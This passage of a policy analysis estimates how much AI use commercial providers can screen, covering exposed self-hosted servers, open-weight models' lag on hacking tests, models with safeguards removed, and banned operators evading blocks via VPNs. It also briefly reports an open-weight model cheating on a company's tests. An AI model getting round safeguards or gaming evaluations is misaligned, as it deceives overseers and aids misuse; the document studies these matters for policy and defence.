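OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026. China alone was expected to use 100 quadrillion in 2026, according to CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026). If that forecast is about right, OpenRouter handled at most about 3% of the world's tokens.

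A share between 1% and 2% would mean that the world used 157 to 313 quadrillion tokens in total, including 57 to 213 quadrillion outside China. Google's model APIs were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate they would process about 17 quadrillion a year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI answers in search engines would add much more. A share of around 2% is therefore believable, but a share of 1% would require the rest of the world to use about twice as many tokens as China.

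The figure for Chinese use is the weakest number in this calculation. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported that daily use had exceeded 500 trillion tokens as of June, but Xinhua put it at more than 140 trillion in August. At 140 trillion a day, China would use about 51 quadrillion tokens a year, and OpenRouter's share could be as high as 6%.

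OpenRouter has also been growing faster than the large providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that it handled just over 1 trillion tokens a day in the autumn of 2025, roughly an eighth of the 8.6 trillion that went through OpenAI's API. By late November 2026 it was handling about 36 trillion a day, more than three-quarters of the October rate for Google's APIs. Because the 2% figure is a yearly average, the share at the end of 2026 was probably higher.

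OpenRouter is still too small to show what the rest of the world is doing. If it carries 2% of the world's tokens, the rise in its open-weight share from 31% to 78% would add only about one percentage point to the worldwide share, unless people elsewhere switched too. They may have switched less. Developers who only want Claude or GPT can buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a marketplace tends to attract customers who compare models and prices. People who use the ChatGPT or Gemini apps don't go through OpenRouter at all.

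### What developers report

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) generally treats a model as open if people can download its weights. In July, Mozilla estimated that such models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* draws on the same research but puts their share of use at 20% of tokens.

Mozilla combined a survey of developers with an analysis of OpenRouter's own data (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*), so neither number is an independent check on OpenRouter. The usage share has the same bias as OpenRouter's data towards people who shop around for models, and it includes almost no self-hosting.

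In a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were building AI features into their applications used open models and 71% used closed ones, so many used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, meaning in a finished product that people rely on, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these figures shows that slightly fewer of all these developers had an open model in production (about 40%) than a closed one (about 45%).

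The gap between open and closed models in production use is wider at large organisations. At small businesses, 53% of users of open models had those models in production, compared with 54% of users of closed models. At large enterprises, the figures were 57% and 73%. Developers named deployment, scaling and maintenance as their main difficulties with open models, and a hosting provider can take over much of that work. A company that wants an open-weight model but has no staff to run one is therefore likely to use a hosting provider, which keeps it within reach of API-level controls.

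Surveys count a developer once, whether their application handles ten requests a day or ten million, so a model's share of developers can differ greatly from its share of usage. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, but such models handled 29% of all tokens passing through Vercel's gateway.

### Self-hosted machines that strangers can find

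Researchers can sometimes observe self-hosting directly, when an owner exposes a machine to the internet by mistake. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS, part of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet, to find machines with this setting. Its report, *Silent Brothers*, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days.

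Most of these machines appeared only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Some machines may also be counted more than once, because home internet connections can change their address.

About 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software as well as write text. At least 201 used a standard set of instructions to ignore safety rules. That count is a minimum because the researchers could see only the instructions that machines exposed. It also leaves out models whose weights have been modified to remove refusals, since they don't need such instructions.

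The scan shows large-scale unsupervised use, but it is a poor sample of self-hosting. It misses careful owners who keep Ollama's default setting and companies that run vLLM on a private network. Criminals who want to avoid attention also have good reason to be careful, so the machines in the scan may have less competent owners than the machines that matter most for safety.

Model servers left open to the internet also let people avoid API-level controls. Someone who has lost an Anthropic account and doesn't have a powerful computer can send requests to a stranger's open server for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. Any harmful traffic will appear to come from the owner's address. SentinelLABS considers this especially attractive for spam, phishing and disinformation, which need a lot of text but not a highly capable model.

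Cloud providers still have some control over many self-hosted models. About a third of the hosts were in the data centres of the largest providers, which can shut off a machine after a complaint, though they don't screen the requests it receives. Another third were on telecoms and residential networks, where nobody has comparable control. For 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method used, the network couldn't be classified.

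### Why model size matters

A model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. The memory needed for the weights, in gigabytes, is roughly

$$\text{memory} = \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, but users can compress them to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. An 8-billion-parameter model then shrinks from 16 gigabytes to 4, small enough to fit on many laptops. The table applies the same calculation to larger models and gives the number of H200 chips (141 gigabytes each) that could hold them. Kimi K3's figure is the size of its published files.

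| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small Qwen or Llama model | 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One H200 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 336 GB | Three H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Twelve H200s |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Servers usually hold eight such chips, so K3 would need at least two servers with a fast connection between them. Software can move part of a model into a computer's ordinary memory instead, but this makes the model much slower.

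In the SentinelLABS scan, the most common models had 8–14 billion parameters and were on 26% of hosts, with models of 1–7 billion close behind. About 72% of the recorded model versions used 4-bit compression. The three most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, all far behind the best models available by then.

Model size also explains why download counts and marketplace token counts seem to conflict. Qwen leads in downloads because Alibaba publishes many small models that people can run themselves. Six small Qwen models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Moonshot and three other developers combined. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek, which mainly publishes large models, led in tokens on OpenRouter, where providers supply the hardware. Most self-hosting probably involves small models like Qwen's, while most use of the strongest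 open-weight models goes through a provider.

Price is another reason to use the API instead of self-hosting K3. Suppose an H200 rents for $3 an hour. Two servers with sixteen chips between them would cost $1,152 a day, which would buy 384 million input tokens at Moonshot's price of $3 per million. A customer who needs fewer tokens a day would save money by using the API, even before counting the wages of someone to maintain the servers. Self-hosting K3 makes sense mainly for organisations that use it constantly or can't let their data leave their premises.

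Someone misusing a model may need it for only a few hours, however. At the same assumed price, four hours on those servers would cost $192. The thief who wants a router exploit could afford that, but would also need to know how to run a model across two machines, and the rental company would have a record of the payment. Hardware costs therefore do more to limit how much people self-host the largest models than to stop someone who needs one for an afternoon.

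### Rough shares for each route

The scan gives a starting point for estimating how many tokens self-hosted models handle. If each of the 23,000 persistent hosts processed an average of 100 tokens a second, counting both input and output, together they would handle 0.2 trillion tokens a day. China's reported 500 trillion a day and the 46 trillion on Google's APIs add up to 546 trillion, so the exposed machines would account for less than 0.1% of the total.

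Nobody knows how many properly protected machines there are for each exposed one. If there are 100, self-hosting would handle 20 trillion tokens a day, or about 4% of the combined total. If there are 1,000, it would handle 200 trillion, or about 27%. The second case requires 23 million busy machines, which seems high, but a few thousand company clusters could do the work of many home computers. The total leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, so the true percentages would be lower in both cases.

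The table uses these assumptions to give a range for each route in mid-2026. The ranges are rough judgements and could be wrong.

| Route | Share of the world's tokens | Basis for the range | Who can screen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API or app, or a partner selling its closed model | About 40% to 98% | What the other two routes leave | The developer or its partner |
| A third-party host of open-weight models | About 1% to 33% | Low: little beyond marketplaces such as OpenRouter. High: Mozilla's estimate of a third, if hosts served all of it | The host |
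| Self-hosting | Under 1% to about 25% | 10 to 1,000 protected machines for each persistent exposed one | Only the user |

On these figures, rules covering every commercial provider in the world would apply to at least three-quarters of tokens, and perhaps nearly all. No single country's law covers them all. Misusers may also self-host much more often than other people, in which case *a* could be well below three-quarters even if the rules covered every provider.

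Rules written only for closed models would miss much more AI use. They would have covered 69% of the tokens on OpenRouter at the start of December 2025 but only 22% a year later, even though every request still went through a company that could have refused it.

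## How far open models trail the closed frontier and what the delay is worth

In the formula for partial coverage, *e* is the share of the original harm that people can still do after switching. It depends largely on how good the best open-weight models are. Researchers usually express how far these models trail the best closed models as a frontier lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Most of the careful measurements of this lag concern hacking.

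### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek with earlier closed models.

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years of it, 19 for people with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In earlier internal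 tests, AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. Breaking in and stealing the data requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best models at hacking.

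The published lag of four to seven months combines results from both kinds of test. AISI trusts the simulated networks less because it has only a few of them. When a model stalls on one, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or couldn't carry out a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. Repeated attempts help if a model succeeds some of the time, but not if it can never complete one of the steps.

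AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI also warned that although open-weight models had matched closed models from February, they wouldn't necessarily soon match the two released in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those two had made some of the largest advances in hacking AISI had seen.

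### Kimi K3 against the leading models

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones reached, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models, which the agencies didn't name, averaged 76% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

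K3 didn't reach the final milestone, full code execution, for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. All of K3's 32% therefore came from partial progress. That progress could help a skilled attacker complete an exploit, but someone who relied on K3 alone would not have had a way to take over the browser.

In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The difference in ability is larger than the difference in step counts because later steps require more specialist knowledge and longer sequences of actions, as TechInformed points out. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gave it initial access.

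K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies had turned off the closed models' filters to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public can't do that. So in July 2026, a burglar who couldn't get round those filters might have got more help from K3 than from a much more capable closed model.

### Why months and ability tell different stories

CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But when CAISI ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 57%. A lag of a few months can leave a large gap in ability if closed models improve quickly in that time. Aspen Digital reports that XBOW, which sells automated security testing, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier.

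The relationship is easier to see with time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. If the lag is *L* months and the best closed models' time horizon doubles every *D* months, closed models can handle tasks longer than open-weight ones by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

If open-weight models trail closed models by eight months, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, closed models can handle tasks twice as long. If the lag shrinks to 5.5 months but the doubling time falls to 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 2.25 times as long. The gap in ability would then have grown even though the lag had shortened.

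These figures are close to AISI's own. The lags are the midpoints of its ranges for 2025 and 2026, and the doubling times are its estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so they don't prove that the gap in ability grew. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed far above even the faster trend.

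An attacker can sometimes make up for a weaker model by using more tokens. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research found GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that open-weight models lag by 5.7 months, the same time it takes for task length to double, so they could handle tasks half as long as closed models could. If open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, using five times as many would more than close that gap. Some obstacles would remain, since K3 didn't achieve full code execution on any ExploitBench task.

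### General ability and the choice of test

Open models often trail by less in general ability than in hacking. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. It found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The four-month lag equaled eight points on Epoch AI's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

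*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score to the release of the open model's weights. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

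Results also depend heavily on which tests researchers choose. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using one set of benchmarks for models of all ages, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, an old test no longer measures the gap between them. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 42% and 80%.

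Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to do well on public tests, as Clark suspected of K3. CAISI had seen a similar pattern in November 2025, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored within one percentage point of GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test but solved only 40% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

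### Tests since August

Z.AI trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When announced in August, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.AI compared.

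Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded, about five months after the company announced Mythos Preview, that comparable models had reached malicious users. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a slightly longer lag for GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index that combines several tests. Anthropic asked whether GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, which a model can do before it matches its rivals at everything else. Anthropic also competes with Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. Some of GLM-5.3's scores may be too high, since Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that it cheated in tests by the company Irregular.

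In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June. On one network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Chance could easily explain these small differences. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model broke into the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so.

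AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held at four to seven months. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so open-weight models may have taken closer to seven months to reach a level that closed models first reached in April.

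The table shows how much the estimates vary. It includes CAISI's result for V4-Pro from May, as summarised by Signal and Syntax.

| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
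| CAISI, via Signal and Syntax | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Several fields | 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 5 months |

The value of *e* therefore depends on the crime and the date. Open-weight models have been able to write convincing scam emails for years, so *e* is close to 1 for a fraudster who needs only that. For someone who wanted a model to take over a browser without expert help, *e* was probably close to 0 in July 2026 and much higher by the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

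### Biology

Researchers know much less about the lag in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. On difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79–83% for three leading American models. The gap is small, but solving set problems is very different from making a pathogen. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on biology tasks is more direct evidence, though nobody has published biology tests as detailed as the hacking tests.

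Whether open-weight models have passed a dangerous level of capability may matter more than how far they trail the frontier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best of these models already outscored PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions by up to 60%. In one study, people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet.

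The same AISI report puts the general lag at four to eight months. If biology follows that pattern, the best open-weight models reached the same level by mid-2026, and the delay for this kind of help is already over. Biology might not follow the pattern, because some developers remove dangerous material from their training data.

### What distillation explains

Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation. They send a closed model many questions and tasks, record the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. The closed model's developer may have spent months of trial and error teaching it to solve hard programming tasks, while the imitators get the finished solutions. Imitators still need a capable model of their own, and they can copy only the output that the closed model's customers can see.

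The technique works, and Anthropic's report of fraudulent accounts gives detailed evidence that Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, have collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. It is much less clear how much this explains the quality of any particular model. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out, so its outputs probably affected only the last stages of K3's training, if they affected it at all.

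The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 did well on general tests but badly at building attacks. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of its answers would contain few examples of hacking. But K3 might also have done badly because Moonshot hadn't concentrated on hacking. GLM-5.3 did much better a few weeks later, after it was trained on hacking tasks, which doesn't require another model's answers. K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts access to. Blocking dangerous outputs may slow imitators, but it evidently didn't stop open-weight developers from catching up at hacking within months.

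These cases don't show how many months distillation saves. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied outputs. If the saving is large, a provider that catches fraudulent accounts also makes people who never use its API wait longer for a good open-weight model. Provider rules would then lower *e* as well as stop the provider's own customers.

### What a few months are worth

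The lag gives defenders time only if every closed developer with a comparable model controls access to it. For Mythos Preview, the delay also depended on OpenAI's controls, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests and was sold to the public with safeguards. The value of that time depends on how much defenders get done.

Suppose defenders remove a fraction *r* of the remaining exposure each month, where exposure means everything that a new model would let attackers break into. After *m* months, the share left is

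$$(1-r)^m$$

If *r* is 5%, 77% of the exposure remains after five months and 60% after ten. The table shows the results for other values of *r*.

| Exposure removed each month | Left after 5 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |

Fixing software twice as fast achieves about as much in five months as doubling the delay. It may also be easier, because a government can pay for more people to fix software but has little control over how quickly Moonshot or Z.AI improves its models.

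A delay also prevents the thefts that would have happened in the meantime. Suppose attackers could steal $10 million in the first month if they had the new model immediately, and the amount they could steal fell by 5% a month as defenders reduced their exposure. They would steal $200 million in total. If they had to wait five months for an open-weight model, the total would be about $155 million, and with a ten-month wait, about $120 million.

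These figures are optimistic because people keep writing new software with new flaws. If new flaws added 3% to the exposure each month while defenders removed 5%, the exposure would fall by about 2% a month, and roughly 90% of it would remain after five months.

### What defenders did with early access

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, shows how much the speed of repair can vary. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had the advantage of maintaining Firefox itself and sending updates directly to users.

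Much of the other software has been slower to improve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed some seven months after the project began. That is equivalent to a steady repair rate of about 0.6% a month, which would leave 97% of the flaws after five months.

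The true rate is probably higher. Anthropic found some of the flaws well after April, so maintainers had less time to fix them, and some fixes may not be in the ledger. Counting flaws also gives a minor bug in an obscure program the same weight as a serious one in a web browser. But the rate would have to be about eight times higher to reach the 5% in the example.

A published fix protects only the people who have installed it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built eight working attacks from them by itself. It built eight more from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't available, and these took full control of the system.

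By October, an open-weight model could do this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It built working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

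Defenders gain more from early access if they publish their fixes before anyone can download a model that turns some patches into attacks. Mozilla published its 423 fixes about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. Maintainers who still have to fix flaws from Anthropic's ledger will publish their patches when such a model is already available, so they will need to get updates to users much faster than before.

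## Whether people who misuse AI switch to open models

A better open-weight model helps a banned fraudster only if the fraudster switches to it. In the formula for partial coverage, *d* is the share of people stopped by the rules who switch to an open-weight model, weighted by the harm they would have done. When open-weight models are nearly as useful as closed ones, the effect of the rules depends heavily on *d*, but there is less evidence about *d* than about any other term in the formula.

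Only people whom the rules stop, and who then carry on with a model outside the rules, count towards *d*. Someone who used an open-weight model from the start hasn't switched, and their misuse is part of the harm that governed providers never handled. Someone who gets around a ban by opening a new account under a false name hasn't switched either. Because the ban didn't stop them, they lower *b*, the fraction of misuse that the rules stop.

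### Who sees misuse

Much of the public evidence on AI misuse comes from companies that caught it on their own services. Every offender in OpenAI's reports used an OpenAI product, because OpenAI wouldn't otherwise have found them. Almost nobody sees what people do with models they run on their own computers.

Suppose 2,000 criminals use AI, half of them through commercial services and half on their own computers. If providers catch 30% of the first group and investigators happen to find 1% of the second, the public hears about 310 cases. Commercial services account for 300 of those, or 97%, although only half of the criminals used them.

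A provider sees only part of an operation through its own service. The Russian operators whose accounts OpenAI banned in October 2026 appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier Russian operation that asked ChatGPT for video prompts, apparently to use in other models. By then, OpenAI was finding more and more offenders who used several models.

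A few studies use evidence from outside a provider's own platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated as well as on misuse of Gemini, so it can include attackers who never used a Google model. Biasini's *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026) analyses prompt records that the security team Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. Those records don't depend on a provider noticing misuse, but they come from programs that use cloud-based AI, such as Claude Code and Gemini, so they can't show how many attackers run a model themselves.

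### The supply of models without safeguards

Researchers can count published altered models. Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) did this for the security company 10a Labs in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that people use to describe models without safeguards, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

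The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. They included 3,471 original models from which someone had deliberately removed the safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts had made originals, and 61% of those had published only one. Repackaging was much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. If a maker's original disappears, the copies usually remain under other people's names.

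Makers of models with safeguards removed published about 89 originals a month until November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, when a free program had automated most of the work. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has become much more accessible.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such a model. The largest group, 37%, were general chatbots. GPT-5 classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on safeguards being absent. It classed the rest as ambiguous.

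Nobody checked those classifications against human judgement. If GPT-5 correctly flagged 90% of the malicious applications but also flagged 10% of the others, the true share of malicious applications would be about 19%. The 1,643 applications averaged about seven stars each (GitHub's equivalent of "likes"), so most probably have few users. But a competent criminal has little reason to publish a fraud program under a public account, and the search couldn't cover private code. The 411 applications could therefore include many that never hurt anyone and omit the most damaging ones.

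The number of altered models also doesn't show whether their users switched from closed ones. A person who downloads an altered model may have recently been refused by Claude, or may never have tried a closed model. Many users want altered models for fiction, security testing or privacy.

Programmers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before the jump in the supply of altered models, and coincided with improvements that made such models easier to install. Garcia and colleagues concluded that the number of new applications tracks ease of use more closely than the number of models available. If misusers behave like these programmers, *d* is lower than an estimate based on the supply of altered models, but it will rise as switching gets easier.

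Many of the models are also weak. About 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Models of that size can write adequate scam messages, but someone who switched to one from a leading closed model would lose most of the help they had been getting with attacking a company's network.

A person who switches to an open model doesn't necessarily need a computer that can run it. 10a Labs describes one company that sells access to models it advertises as uncensored, alongside ordinary closed models, for as little as $0.20 per million input tokens. Moonshot charges fifteen times as much for Kimi K3. The company's service is close to the unfiltered website that would undermine the argument about casual misusers. But the company is a commercial provider, so a law that covered third-party hosts could apply to it.

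The growing number of altered models has not obviously led to a new kind of crime so far. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that most AI-enabled attacks observed in the first half of 2026 added AI to existing methods instead of running autonomously. Many offenders who lost access to one model could therefore go back to working without AI.

### Offenders who stay with commercial services

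Some of the operators behind the two influence operations that OpenAI banned in October 2026 had already bypassed a restriction on access to its models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, while the Iranians used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, so the Russians connected through VPNs. The Iranians also used VPNs, as did a pro-Russian group that, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had banned in August.

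All of these people could have downloaded Qwen or a Mistral model for free, but they evaded a block to use ChatGPT instead. Similarly, when American states restricted pornography websites, VPNs undid more of the effect than switching to other sites did. Such evasion reduces *b*, and a provider can limit it by checking identities better.

These cases don't show what the operators did after being banned, except that the Russian operation in the 2025 report had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. One returning operation is weak evidence of what banned operators usually do, particularly because OpenAI could never have reported an operation that left for good.

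Fraud is a good test of whether offenders prefer commercial services, because open-weight models have been able to write convincing scam messages for years. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men and connected a flirtatious "receptionist" chatbot to OpenAI's API. They also used ChatGPT to analyse their accounts and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. Some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". They evidently weren't very worried about being caught, and they have little reason to set up their own model unless that changes.

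Services that sell AI to criminals often depend on commercial providers. The security firm ThreatDown (2026) examined several of these online services and found that they relied on legitimate vendors, including Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and OpenRouter. A buyer who thinks they have left the commercial providers may still be using one through a reseller. If the provider notices, it can cut off the reseller and all of the reseller's customers.

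Criminals also pay for stolen access. Underground prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to a Google report summarised in The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. People wouldn't pay those prices if a free download served them just as well. However, prices can rise because providers close accounts faster and leave fewer to sell, and some buyers may want expensive computing at a discount.

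BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites and found that over 77% were about getting round restrictions in public models. This suggests strong demand for those models, but it doesn't measure how many criminals use them, because someone whose model never refuses has no reason to ask for help with refusals. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) addressed usage more directly in July, saying that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable expertise and computing power.

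### Offenders who use open models

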